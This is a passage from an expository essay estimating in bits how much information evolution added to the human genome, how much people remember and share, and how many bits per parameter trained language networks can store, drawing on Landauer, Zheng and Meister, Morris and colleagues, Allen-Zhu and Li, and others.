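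Any further single change would then be harmful, so all 5 million letters appear to be conserved. Counting them at 2 bits each gives 10 million bits of information, although nearly every letter arose by chance. Real genes interact less than this, but they do interact, so 76 MB may overstate what selection has added. The figure could also be too low, because sites under selection too weak to detect may together hold a good deal of information.

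A designer who only wants a working substitute may not need the letters that began as accidents, since a different random start would probably have led to another genome that works about as well. If so, the number of bits selection added is a better guide to the minimum than the number of conserved letters. Baum's estimate was based on how rare a working protein is, rather than on a list of its amino acids, for the same reason.

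The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a difficulty with this in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. If a program grows mostly from random bits and someone makes K deliberate choices along the way, those K choices may not be enough to rebuild a similar program, because the result also depends on the random bits. A short pseudorandom generator could perhaps replace those bits, but Aaronson notes that the argument would then rely on an unproved conjecture about such generators.

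### From ape to human

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about 7 million years ago, which is 280,000 generations at 25 years each. The table shows how much information selection could have added in the human lineage at different rates.

| Assumption | Bits per generation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Kimura's rate | 0.29 | 10 KB |
| One bit | 1 | 35 KB |
| The example from Hledík and colleagues | 600 | 21 MB |
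| MacKay's rate for a genome of 10⁸ bits | 10,000 | 350 MB |

The last total is impossible, because a genome of 10⁸ bits can hold only 12.5 MB. In MacKay's model, such a genome would have no bad positions left to improve after about 20,000 generations. If his assumptions are right, time hasn't limited human evolution.

The DNA gives another limit. About 1.2 per cent of single letters, or some 37 million, differ between the two species, and roughly half of those changes happened on the human side. Recording the position and new letter of each change takes about 10 bits, so a list of all 18 million would take about 24 MB. Inserted, deleted and duplicated stretches would add to this.

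Most of the changes on the list probably have no effect. At one bit per generation, selection could have accounted for only about 27,000 of them, or one in 700. If it accounted for one in a hundred, those changes would take up about 0.24 MB. The total is therefore probably between 10 KB and a few megabytes, which includes changes for upright walking, teeth, skin and resistance to disease as well as intelligence. Smith's estimates for intelligence, 6 and 81 KB, are near the bottom of this range, but only because he assumed a difference of 2 per cent.

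Worden concludes that humans share about 99 per cent of their brain design with other primates. The human brain grew rapidly over about 2 million years, less than 1 per cent of the time that animals have had brains, and he thinks this growth mostly added more of the same circuits. His percentage depends on the one-bit limit and on a fairly steady rate of change. The broader conclusion that the step from ape to human needed little new information is more secure, because the DNA comparison also supports it.

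However, like Smith's figures, all these totals estimate K(human|ape), so they don't cover the ape's own brain. Kimura's total for animals since the Cambrian is over 350 times 35 KB, and even that leaves out everything their ancestors had already evolved.

A small amount of information can also have a large effect. An extra round of cell division that doubles the number of neurons in the cortex might take only about 25 bits to specify: 15 to pick one of 23,000 genes, and 10 to pick one of 1,000 possible times for it to switch off. The size of the genetic change is therefore weak evidence of how much more capable the resulting brain is.

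Worden's argument about language has this problem. He rejects a theory by Bolhuis, Chomsky and colleagues that language depends on merge, an operation that combines words into phrases and phrases into larger ones, and that this ability appeared in a single event within the last 200,000 years. Worden calculates that in a population of about 10,000, the chance of one person acquiring 24 bits of suitable new design at once is about one in 2,000. But there have been 8,000 generations in that time, so if each were a fresh trial with the same odds, the event would have happened about four times. He also considers a change of fewer than 24 bits remarkably small for such an important ability, but a small change in timing might need no more than that. The one-bit limit, if it holds, makes a large, newly evolved language system unlikely but doesn't rule out a small change that made language possible.

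## How much people know, and how much of it they share

Psychologists have estimated how much people have learned by testing how much they remember. Most of these estimates fall between about a hundred megabytes and a few gigabytes. Counts of the connections in the brain suggest that it could store over ten thousand times as much.

### Two bits per second

Thomas Landauer, a researcher at Bell Communications Research, made the best-known estimate in *How Much Do People Remember* (1986). He wanted to measure the "functional information content" of memory, which is the information a person must have retained to do as well as people do on memory tests, regardless of how much space the brain uses to store it.

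*How Many Bytes in Human Memory* (Merkle, 1988) describes Landauer's method. Landauer reanalysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables, then took tests minutes or days later. The tests were often multiple-choice, which people can answer even from a vague memory. Many experiments also tested people who had never seen or heard the material, to measure how many correct answers came from guessing. Landauer converted the difference in scores between the two groups into bits and divided it by the time people had spent on the material.

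For written text, the calculation went as follows, according to Smith:

1. People who had never seen a passage could guess 48 per cent of the words missing from it.
2. People who had already read the whole passage could guess 63 per cent.
3. The gain from reading it was therefore log₂(63/48), or about 0.4 bits per word.
4. People read about three words a second, so they retained 1.2 bits per second.

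Landauer needed another method for pictures, because the test was to tell old pictures from new ones. He imagined that memory holds a random code for each picture (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019, *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*). Suppose someone has seen 1,000 pictures and mistakes one new picture in ten for an old one. With about 10,000 possible codes, a new picture would match one of the 1,000 stored codes a tenth of the time, so each code takes about 13 bits. Landauer estimated 10 to 14 bits per picture, and later experiments gave 13.8 bits for adults and 10.4 for young children. Allowing for viewing time, Landauer found a rate of 2.3 bits per second.

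The other materials gave similar rates, so Landauer took 2 bits per second as typical. Over 70 years of 16-hour days, that comes to about 2.9 billion bits (Smith gives 2 billion). Landauer also estimated that memory loses about a billionth of its content every second, or 3 per cent a year. At that rate, a store of 2 billion bits loses 2 bits a second, as much as the person takes in, so it can't grow larger. Smith reports that Landauer was uneasy about how crude this loss rate was. Landauer's final estimate was about 10⁹ bits, or 125 MB.

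The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky reached a similar total by counting facts, as Freitas and Merkle (2004) report in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. Two databases of common-sense knowledge had about a million entries each, and Minsky suspected they would have to be at least ten times larger to match a not very well-informed person. He supposed a person needs 10 to 100 million units of knowledge at a few hundred bits each, and put the total at a few hundred megabytes, though the top of his range would come to several gigabytes.

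At these rates, people soon learn more information than they inherit. Someone who retains 2 bits per waking second takes about 14 years to learn 76 MB, the amount of DNA that natural selection appears to maintain.

### From test scores to bits

The weakest step in Landauer's calculation is turning test scores into bits. Smith objects that the percentage of correct guesses doesn't show how uncertain people were about the rest. For example, Landauer had argued that ordinary prose carries about 1 bit per word because people can guess about half of the missing words. But if half the words were predictable and each of the others had 64 equally likely possibilities, the average would be 3 bits per word. In a better experiment, people bet money on the next letter of a text, and their bets implied about 1.3 bits per letter, or roughly 7 bits per word.

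In his correction, Smith counts 10 bits for each word that a reader can guess only after reading the text. Reading raised the rate of correct guesses by 15 percentage points, so readers retained about 1.5 bits per word, or 4.5 bits per second. He settles on 5 bits per second and about 10¹⁰ bits (1,250 MB) over a lifetime.

He is right about the logarithm, but the 10 bits is also a guess. The words people can fill in after one reading may be easier than average, in which case the true gain is smaller. The total is also on the high side, because 5 bits per second over 70 years comes to only 7.4 billion bits even if nobody forgets anything. Still, Landauer's figure could easily be ten times too low. Smith would like someone to repeat the experiments using bets.

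Smith gives a range of 10¹⁰ to 10¹³ bits for human memory, and the upper end depends on a single person. In 1970, researchers described a teacher called Elizabeth who could look at a pattern of a million random dots with one eye and, hours later, look at a matching pattern with the other. She then saw a three-dimensional shape that appears only when the brain combines both patterns. If she could have memorised a new pattern every 15 minutes for 50 years, at 10 bits per dot, she would have stored about 10¹³ bits (1.25 million MB). But the shapes were simple, such as a T, and Smith admits that she might have managed by remembering 1 per cent of the dots. No later study has confirmed the result, so the upper estimate is poorly supported.

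Memory feats that other people could check involve much less information. Rajan Mahadevan recited 31,811 digits of π, which is about 13 KB. The *Shass Pollak*, a group of mostly Polish Jews, memorised the Babylonian Talmud so thoroughly that they could name the word at a given place on any of its 5,422 pages. At 2,800 characters a page and 1.3 bits per character (the figure for English), the text holds about 20 million bits, or 2.5 MB. Smith treats this as a confident lower bound on what a person can remember. It leaves out everything else the group's members knew.

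### Ten bits per second

People can't remember more than they take in, so the speed of perception limits memory. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) collects measurements of how fast people handle information. The rates were around 10 bits per second in very different tasks.

| Task | Information | Time | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing English at 120 words a minute | 10 bits (10 letters at 1 bit each) | 1 second | 10 |
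| Memorising 1,467 binary digits | 1,467 bits | 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 226 bits | 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits | 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |

The memory and puzzle figures come from world-class competitors. A pack of cards holds 226 bits because it has about 2²²⁶ possible orders.

These rates count only differences that matter to the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) explains that a typist's choice of key counts as information because it changes the result. Zheng and Meister treat the force of the keystroke as noise.

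They calculate that someone who took in 10 bits per second for 100 years without sleeping would acquire about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or just under 4,000 MB. They describe this as the pace of a champion card memoriser, but the champion's actual rate would give about 7,000 MB. Their survey also includes reading at up to 45 bits per second and recognising objects at up to 50, and the higher of these rates would give about 20,000 MB. Nobody keeps up such rates for a lifetime or remembers everything, so 4,000 MB is a generous estimate of the knowledge a person can consciously recall. It is also consistent with Landauer's figure if people retain about a fifth of what they attend to.

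It is harder to tell whether people also learn a great deal without noticing. The senses deliver around 10⁹ bits per second, mostly from the eyes, and some of that might change the brain without reaching attention. Zheng and Meister reply with an experiment on kittens that grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens saw edges at orientations spanning about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and their visual cortex partly reorganised. Even if their brains adapted perfectly, the kittens learned only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. The same adjustment applies everywhere in the visual field, so the brain doesn't have to learn it separately at each point.

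This answer works for simple statistics such as the angles of edges, but it doesn't cover learning to tell thousands of objects apart or to hit a tennis ball. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) cites an objection by Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who accept the limit of 10 bits per second for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. They argue that such control occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information. If they are right, the limit applies to conscious knowledge, and the size of motor skills remains unmeasured.

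### The size of a language

Mollica and Piantadosi made a more detailed estimate of an adult's knowledge of English. They divided it into five parts and asked how many bits it takes to pick out the right version of each from the plausible alternatives.

| Part | Calculation | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 50 sounds × 15 bits | 750 bits | 375–1,500 |
| Forms of words | 40,000 words × 10 bits | 400,000 bits | 200,000–640,000 |
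| Meanings of words | 40,000 words × 300 bits | 12,000,000 bits | 553,809–40,000,000 |
| How common words are | 40,000 words × 2 bits | 80,000 bits | 40,000–120,000 |
| Grammar | Structure of 111 sentences | 697 bits | 134–1,394 |
| Total | | 1.56 MB | 0.1–5.1 MB |

The estimate of how much people know about word frequency comes from an experiment in which 251 people judged which of two words was more frequent. They were right 76.6 per cent of the time, about as often as if they had sorted all words into four frequency classes, which takes 2 bits per word.

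For grammar, the researchers counted the ways of grouping the words in a sentence. A three-word sentence has two possible groupings: the last two words belong together in "Bill met John", and the first two in "Jill's sister cried". Choosing between them takes 1 bit. An 11-word sentence has 16,796 possible groupings, so choosing among them takes 14 bits. The researchers added up the bits for 111 textbook sentences meant to cover the main structures of English.

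The resulting 697 bits, or 87 bytes, looks too low. Smith's list of program sizes includes a parser, which works out the structure of sentences, and its settings for English alone take up 2,426 bytes after compression. But even this is tiny compared with 1.56 MB.

The total therefore depends almost entirely on word meanings. Mollica and Piantadosi place each word in a space of 300 dimensions, where words with similar meanings are close together. They used distances between words in a lexical database to estimate how much knowing a word narrows down its position, and got about 1 bit per dimension. For the lower estimate, they assumed that a child is born with 40,000 concepts and only has to match each one to a word. There are 40,000! ways to do that, and picking the right one takes 553,809 bits.

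The blog post *How much information is in a language* praises the paper's question but calls its assumptions unconvincing. The main problem is that the estimate doesn't count the information needed to specify the 300-dimensional space. Knowing where "accordion" lies in that space distinguishes accordions from other things only for someone who already has ideas of music, machines and hands. The 1.56 MB figure is therefore a conditional complexity, which assumes an understanding of the world. The estimate also leaves out tone of voice, the conventions of conversation and which words tend to follow one another.

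Even the upper estimate of 5 MB is 4 per cent of Landauer's total. If both figures are roughly right, nearly all of what a person knows is about the world rather than their language.

### Room for storage in the brain

Physical estimates start from synapses, because most neuroscientists think the brain stores memories mainly by changing synapses' strength. Zheng and Meister multiply 10¹⁴ synapses by 5 bits each, enough to distinguish 32 strengths, and get 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, or 62.5 million MB, which they round to 50 terabytes. *Fermi Estimation for Neural Networks* credits the 5 bits to 2015 work by Bartol and colleagues on synapses in the hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories. The same essay assumes ten times as many synapses, which would raise the capacity to 625 million MB.

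Even the lower figure is about 16,000 times Zheng and Meister's ceiling on what a person could take in, and 500,000 times Landauer's estimate of what people retain. Most of the gap arises because the multiplication measures how much the brain's connections could store rather than how much they do store. It counts every possible combination of connection strengths as a usable memory. But inherited wiring rules or chance set many of the connections, so their strengths may hold little that the person has learned.

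The brain may also use far more than one bit of capacity to store each bit of knowledge. Landauer speculated that this surplus lets people retrieve facts flexibly and creatively. Zheng and Meister suggest that it allows for inefficient learning rules or massive redundancy. They find little evidence that the brain keeps spare copies of whole neurons, so any redundancy is probably in how memories are spread across synapses.

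Behavioural tests leave out some of what people have learned. Merkle points out that Landauer didn't measure how many bits it takes to learn to ride a bicycle, and the same goes for recognising a voice or judging the weight of a cup. If people retained 100 bits of this kind in every waking second, fifty times Landauer's rate for facts, they would have about 18,000 MB after 70 years. That would be much more than Landauer's total, but less than a three-thousandth of the brain's estimated capacity.

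The synapse count might not even be a safe upper bound. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* (Cook, 2026) reviews evidence that the brain doesn't keep memories only in synapses. Fruit fly larvae that learn to avoid a smell still avoid it as adults, although the relevant synapses break down while the larva turns into a fly. In the mouse hippocampus, most of the small outgrowths that carry synapses last only about two weeks. Cook's suggestion that the machinery for reading genes also stores memories is speculative. If something like it were true, the brain would have more capacity than the synapses provide, but the behavioural estimates wouldn't change.

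A machine needs to match only what people retain, because it doesn't have to store that knowledge as wastefully as the brain does. The best available range for one person's conscious knowledge is therefore about 125 to 4,000 MB, plus an unknown amount for skills and perception.

### Adding up everyone's knowledge

At 10⁹ bits each, eight billion people store a total of 8 × 10¹⁸ bits, or 10¹² MB. Most of this is repetition, even among people who speak different languages. In The Week's *Kids absorb 12.5 million bits of information to master a language* (2019), Piantadosi says that bilingual people probably don't store twice as much about word meanings, because languages share many of them. Genomes also overlap, so a new person's genome adds less than a thousandth of its full size to a large collection.

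A joint store needs only one copy of each fact. If a hundred people know something, each of them accounts for a hundredth of that copy. The total for a population is therefore

total = n × B × u,

where n is the number of people and B is how much each of them knows. The unshared fraction, u, is the average of 1/k over everything in people's memories, where k is the number of people who know a given item. It would be 1 per cent if exactly a hundred people knew each item. It would also be about 1 per cent if a hundredth of each memory were private and nearly everyone knew the rest.

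Nobody has measured u, but one case gives a rough idea of its size. A woman known to researchers as AJ could say what she had done, what the weather was like and what was in the news on almost any date since her early teens. Smith assumes she remembered five events a day, at 200 bits each, which comes to about 10⁷ bits over 28 years, or 1 per cent of Landauer's total. He thinks this is probably far too low for AJ, but most people remember much less about their days than she did, and they share many of those memories with relatives and colleagues. So 1 per cent is a reasonable guess for u, though it could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

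| Unshared fraction | New information per person | Total for 8 billion people | Time for each person to type it | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 125 MB | 1,000 billion MB | 28,000 hours | $1,000 trillion |
| 10% | 12.5 MB | 100 billion MB | 2,800 hours | $100 trillion |
| 1% | 1.25 MB | 10 billion MB | 280 hours | $10 trillion |
| 0.1% | 0.125 MB | 1 billion MB | 28 hours | $1 trillion |

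At 1 per cent, the total is about 8 × 10¹⁶ bits. The typing times assume an expert typist's rate of 10 bits per second, and the costs are scaled from an estimate by Matt Mahoney.

### Mahoney's quadrillion dollars

In *The Future of AI*, Mahoney (2025) repeats his 2013 estimate that automating all human labour would cost $1 quadrillion ($1,000 trillion). Most of that would pay for collecting a billion bits of knowledge from each person, at the speed people can speak or type.

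The essay doesn't break down its quadrillion-dollar estimate, but divided among 8 billion people it comes to $125,000 each. Typing a billion bits at 10 bits per second takes about 28,000 hours, or 14 years of full-time work, so the pay would be about $4.50 an hour. Speech is faster, at 39 bits per second according to Zheng and Meister, which would cut the time to about 7,100 hours and raise the pay to nearly $18 an hour. Both wages are believable, so the estimate is about right for collecting *everything* that everyone knows, including the same common knowledge 8 billion times.

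If only 1 per cent of each person's knowledge is new and an interviewer could skip the rest, the cost would fall to about $10 trillion. A machine that already stored what most people know could come fairly close to this by skipping any question whose answer it could predict.

In the 2025 essay, Mahoney suggests that the cost of collecting knowledge may now be obvious, because three years of AI had not yet noticeably affected the job market. Slow adoption, or the lack of some ability other than knowledge, could explain this equally well.

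People have also written down much of what they share. Smith estimates that the books in the world's libraries hold about 10¹³ bits, or 1.25 million MB. A machine can read them, so nobody has to be paid to dictate what they contain. They amount to only about 0.01% of the 10 billion MB in the table, but most of the rest is of little use at work because it is personal detail, such as what someone's kitchen looked like.

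The amount of knowledge a job requires is a better guide to the cost of automating it. A person learning at Landauer's rate of 2 bits per second retains at most about 1.8 MB in a 2,000-hour working year, or 4.5 MB at Smith's rate. A new employee usually becomes useful well within a year, so the knowledge specific to one workplace is probably no more than a few megabytes. Many people also do nearly the same job, and a machine that has learned it once can be copied.

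Mahoney is still right that some of this knowledge exists only in people's heads. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* argues that knowledge matters at least as much as computing power for most important mental work, and that computing power can't simply replace it. An office manager, for example, knows which supplier delivers late and which director dislikes long emails. But a machine could learn these things the way a new colleague does, by reading the files, watching and asking. It would then collect much of this knowledge during useful work, without separate paid interviews.

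Collecting people's knowledge could cost more than Mahoney's estimate implies. People repeat themselves, forget to mention what seems obvious and can't put many of their skills into words, so real interviews would yield fewer than 10 new bits per second. A machine would need demonstrations or its own practice to learn those skills.

### What each meaning of "human-level" requires

The totals vary so widely that a size for "human knowledge" means little unless it is clear whose knowledge the machine has to hold.

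| What the machine must hold | Rough size |
|---|---|
| Enough to learn and look things up as an adult does | Between 1.5 and 95 MB |
| One person's conscious knowledge | 125–4,000 MB |
| The expertise of every occupation | About 180,000 MB |
| Everything that anyone knows | 1–100 billion MB |

Under the least demanding interpretation, the machine may look up facts, but it still needs a language and enough general knowledge to understand what it finds. The lower figure covers only the language, while the upper figure covers everything an 18-year-old would have retained at 2 bits per second without forgetting anything. Much of that would be private memories the machine wouldn't need. Skills and perception would add to both figures.

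The figure for occupations is a rough estimate based on invented round numbers. Suppose the world has 10,000 occupations that share no knowledge, and each takes ten years of full-time learning. At 1.8 MB a year, they total 180,000 MB. Real occupations overlap a great deal (a surgeon and a vet, for example, learn much of the same anatomy), but many also have specialities that one person couldn't master in ten years. Even ten times this figure would be more than five hundred times smaller than the lowest total for everything that anyone knows.

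A machine able to do every job would therefore need far more knowledge than one person has, but only a small fraction of what humanity knows. The rest is mostly private memory, which a machine would need only if it had to replace particular people for their families and friends.

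## How many bits a trained network can store

A network's file size is the number of parameters multiplied by the bits used to store each one. Training doesn't change it, so it is a poor measure of how much the network has learned. A network's storage capacity is the most information about its training data that it can hold, and the amount it has learned may be well below that.

For example, Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model takes up about 32,000 MB at 32 bits per parameter. If each parameter can store 3.6 bits, as one set of experiments suggests, the model's capacity is about 3,600 MB. It is harder to measure how much the model has learned, because that depends on the training text and on how the network learned from it.

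### Storing random strings

Researchers can measure a network's capacity by training it on data that has no patterns, so that it can improve only by memorising. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, did this with transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each training sequence had 64 tokens, each chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token takes 11 bits to specify, so a sequence holds 704 bits, and the other sequences don't help to predict it.

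As in DNA compression, a sequence that the network gives probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to encode. If a 704-bit sequence needs only 100 bits after training, the weights must hold the other 604. The researchers added up these savings over all the sequences and repeated the experiment with larger datasets until the total stopped rising. They took the highest total as the network's capacity.

In networks of 100,000 to 20 million parameters, capacity was roughly proportional to size, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A network with 6.86 million parameters stored 25.1 million bits, or about 3.1 MB, in a file of 13.7 MB. One caption in the paper gives this network's capacity as "23.9 MB", which must mean megabits, since 23.9 megabytes wouldn't fit in the file.

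Using 32 bits for each parameter instead of 16 doubles the file size but raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Most of the extra bits therefore stored nothing about the data. These figures measure what training achieved, so a better training method might store more in the same network.

### Telling memorisation from generalisation

With real text, a network can also improve by learning the language. If it correctly completes "What is 2¹⁰⁰?", it may have stored the answer or worked it out. Morris and colleagues separate the two by comparing the network with a reference model, usually a larger one trained on much more text. If the reference gives a passage probability r and the network gives it probability p, the network has memorised

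log₂(1/r) − log₂(1/max(r, p)) bits.

Suppose the reference needs 200 bits to encode a passage and the network needs 150. The network has then memorised 50 bits that general knowledge of the language doesn't supply. If the reference also needs only 150, the formula gives zero memorised bits.

When the training set was small, the networks memorised individual passages. Once the data exceeded their capacity, they memorised less and became better at predicting new text. Morris and colleagues mention the theory that a full network has to save space by storing what its examples have in common. With a large training set free of duplicates, the networks completed passages they had seen about as often as passages they hadn't. So a network that reproduces a sentence from its training data may not have stored it.

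The result depends on the reference model. A large reference model has also stored the fact that Paris is the capital of France, so the formula counts this fact as generalisation, although most people would call it knowledge. The measure is useful for deciding whether a model has memorised someone's private letter, but it leaves out most of the common knowledge a human-level machine would need.

### Storing facts

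Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a network can store, using biographies of invented people. Each biography gives a birth date, a birth city, a university, a subject, an employer and the employer's city. Together with the choice of pronoun, these details take 47.6 bits per person. The network also has to learn which of 160 million possible names are in use. With a million people, this adds about log₂ 160, or 7.3 bits each, for a total of about 55 million bits. The count of stored bits includes only the words that state a fact, and it falls when the network is wrong or unsure.

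After 1,000 exposures to each fact, networks of 1 million to 500 million parameters stored up to about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. They learned the biographies almost perfectly when the facts came to no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, so storing the biographies of a million people takes a network of about 30 million parameters. After only 100 exposures, the best networks stored about 1 bit per parameter.

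Varying a fact's wording from one exposure to the next didn't reduce capacity, and it made the knowledge easier to use. In earlier work, the same researchers found that a network trained on one fixed wording of a biography could recite it but could hardly answer questions about it.

Network design made little difference to capacity after 1,000 exposures to each fact. Even networks without the layers that process each token separately, which many researchers think hold most of the facts, stored about 2 bits per parameter. Using only 8.8 per cent of the parameters at a time reduced capacity by a factor of only 1.3, so capacity depends mostly on the total number of parameters.

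Rounding the trained weights from 16 bits to 8 barely reduced capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. With this method of rounding, storing a billion bits of facts would therefore take a file of 1,000 MB at 16 bits, 500 MB at 8 bits and about 710 MB at 4 bits.

The quality of the training text matters much more. When seven-eighths of the text was useless, networks stored only a twentieth as much of the useful part after 100 exposures as they did without the useless text. After 1,000 exposures, the loss shrank from twentyfold to 1.3-fold. Adding a marker to the start of every useful passage cut the twentyfold loss to twofold, because the networks learned which passages were useful.

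Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that a network with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits (1,750 MB), which they believe is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. They estimate that those sources contain about 20.5 billion words, so their claim holds only if the text averages less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word. That might be right, but it is a guess, whereas the capacity figure is based on measurements.

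The researchers also prove a lower bound. To be able to store any possible set of random facts, a network needs at least as many different settings of its weights as there are possible sets. The million biographies therefore need at least 55 million bits of weights, or 6.9 MB, however good the training is. A programmer could avoid this for one particular set of facts by writing them into the source code, but the code would then have to hold the same 55 million bits. The bound doesn't directly apply to human knowledge, because real facts have patterns and nobody knows how far they can be compressed.

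### Why later measurements differ

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found a much lower capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter. Their networks had only about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters and had to learn one random label for each random string of four tokens. The figure was probably lowered by dropout, which switched off random parts of the network during training, and by strong weight decay, which kept pulling the weights towards zero. Both are common ways to discourage memorisation. Song and Ye say that the amounts they measured are not an upper limit.

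In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) repeated the random-string method on LoRA adapters, small sets of new parameters added to a network whose own parameters stay fixed. On a small network, the adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per new parameter, compared with 3.95 bits per parameter when training could change the whole network. Among adapters of about the same size, one attached to the layers that process each token separately stored 3.06 bits per parameter, while one attached to the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, stored 2.03.

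An adapter's capacity can also depend on a single number in the fixed network. On a network with random weights, an adapter stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, because the output layer could never make any token more than about 2 per cent likely. When Tan and colleagues let training adjust one number that scaled the outputs, capacity rose to 3.23 bits per parameter. That was slightly more than on a network trained on text, so earlier training hadn't created extra room for random data. Measured capacity was also 14 to 34 per cent lower after 16,000 training steps than after 256,000.

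A third 2026 study seems to contradict the idea that capacity is proportional to size. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, trained one-layer transformers on random facts in the form "Paris, capital of, France". They looked for the smallest width at which a network could recall every fact, where width is how many numbers represent each token. For N between 45 and 49,920 facts, the minimum width was close to

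d = 2.756 ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09.

By this formula, increasing the number of facts from 6,240 to 49,920 raises the width only from 14 to about 20. The largest set of facts contains about 700,000 bits, and the network that learned it had 4,617 parameters outside its vocabulary table. Storing the whole set in those parameters would require about 150 bits per parameter, more than a 32-bit number can hold.

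Most of the information must therefore be in the vocabulary table, which has one row for every name. The table grows in proportion to the number of facts, and in the largest network it made up 99 per cent of the parameters. Basareh and colleagues found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for the six largest datasets when they counted every parameter. The logarithmic formula is useful for choosing a network's width, but it doesn't show that a large model can hold far more knowledge than earlier studies suggested.

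Their experiments show how much training methods matter. The networks saw each fact up to 40,000 times, and the researchers tuned many more training settings than usual. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the number of parameters outside the table had to grow faster than the number of facts. Careful tuning also let the networks use patterns in the facts. A narrower network was enough if every "A is a sibling of B" came with "B is a sibling of A".

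| Study | What the network stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | 3.51–3.83 |
| Tan and colleagues, whole network | Random strings | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues, adapters | Random strings | 2.0–3.4 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | Biographies | about 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | Biographies | about 1 |
| Basareh and colleagues, larger datasets | Random facts | 2.04–2.19 |
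| Song and Ye | Random labels | 0.785 |

Two bits per parameter is a reasonable figure for facts a network has seen many times. The figure for random strings may be higher because the network only has to continue a string from its beginning, whereas it has to recall a fact from a name across many different sentences.

### Repeated computation

A network can also do more computation with the same parameters by passing its data through the same layers several times before giving an answer. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied whether these extra passes let a network store more knowledge or only make better use of what it has stored.

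In one storage test, networks of 1 million to 40 million parameters were trained on invented biographies, with 1,000 exposures to each fact. The networks stored about 2 bits per parameter, whether they used their layers once or four times.

To test the use of knowledge, they gave networks nested sums to work out without writing down any steps. The arithmetic was modulo 23, meaning only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts, so guessing would be right about 4 per cent of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for sums of three lengths.

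| Network | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, used once | 21.5 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| 2 layers, used six times | 98.1 | 96.3 | 78.0 |
| 3 layers, used once | 75.4 | 29.8 | 11.0 |
| 3 layers, used four times | 97.9 | 95.8 | 92.2 |
| 12 different layers, used once | 93.6 | 94.4 | 34.8 |

Two layers used six times did better than twelve different layers, with about a sixth of the layer weights and the same amount of computation. Zhu and colleagues also found that looped networks needed fewer examples to learn to answer questions that combine three facts, such as who taught the instructor of someone's teacher. These tasks suit repetition unusually well, because each step applies the same kind of rule. The results still suggest that the part of a machine that reasons could be much smaller than the part that stores its facts, and that extra computing time can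 replace some of the reasoning part but not the stored facts.

### Reading learned content off a loss curve

A network doesn't necessarily fill its capacity. Tan and colleagues trained the same adapter on three-digit addition, once from written answers and once from rewards for its own attempts. Both versions were equally accurate, but the one trained on written answers stored about three times as much information about its particular examples. The researchers also hid two-digit secrets in some of the answers. The version trained on written answers stored 92 per cent of the secrets' content, while the version trained on rewards stored none, because it rarely or never tried the right secret and so wasn't rewarded for it.

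Learned content can also take far more parameters than the underlying rule seems to need. Song and Ye trained networks on division modulo a prime number. For the prime 113, the training answers contain about 43,000 bits, and storing them would take a network of about 55,000 parameters at the capacity per parameter they had measured. The smallest networks that learned the task were slightly below that size, so they must have stored something more compact than a list of answers. But a programmer can write the rule in a few lines, so even the smallest of these networks was far from the shortest program for the task.

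Prequential coding estimates learned content from the way prediction errors fall during training. A sender wants to transmit the training data to a receiver:

1. Both start with the same untrained network and the same training code.
2. The sender encodes the next piece of data using the network's current predictions, which takes log₂(1/p) bits.
3. Both train their networks on that piece, so the two networks stay identical.
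4. They repeat this until the receiver has all the data.

The receiver now also has the trained network, although nobody sent its weights. The total number of bits sent is the area under the loss curve, which plots the cost of each new piece of data as training goes on. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) divides this area at the height of the curve's last point. The area below that height is the cost of encoding the data with the finished network, and the area above it is an estimate of the information in the network:

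learned content ≈ Σ [log₂(1/pᵢ(xᵢ)) − log₂(1/p_final(xᵢ))],

where pᵢ is the network's prediction just before it trains on xᵢ. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) calls this part the excess loss.

Suppose a network with 100 million parameters trains on a billion tokens. Its loss falls linearly from 10 bits per token to 4 over the first 100 million tokens, then stays at 4. The area between the loss curve and the final loss is a triangle of ½ × 6 × 100 million = 300 million bits, or 37.5 MB. The network's file is 200 MB at 16 bits per parameter, and its capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter is 45 MB. The other 4 billion bits sent encode details of the text that the finished network still can't predict.

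The earlier recipe bound counted all the training data as part of the description of the weights. Prequential coding improves on this because it is meant to exclude the part of the data that the network models as random.

The method can give very small estimates. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) applied it to the labels of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Sending the labels to a receiver who already had the images took 4,100 bits, about 2 per cent of the labels' uncompressed size, and the trained network recognised 99.5 per cent of new digits. By this estimate, the network learned at most about half a kilobyte of information from the labels. The receiver would still need the images and the training code, and would have to repeat the training.

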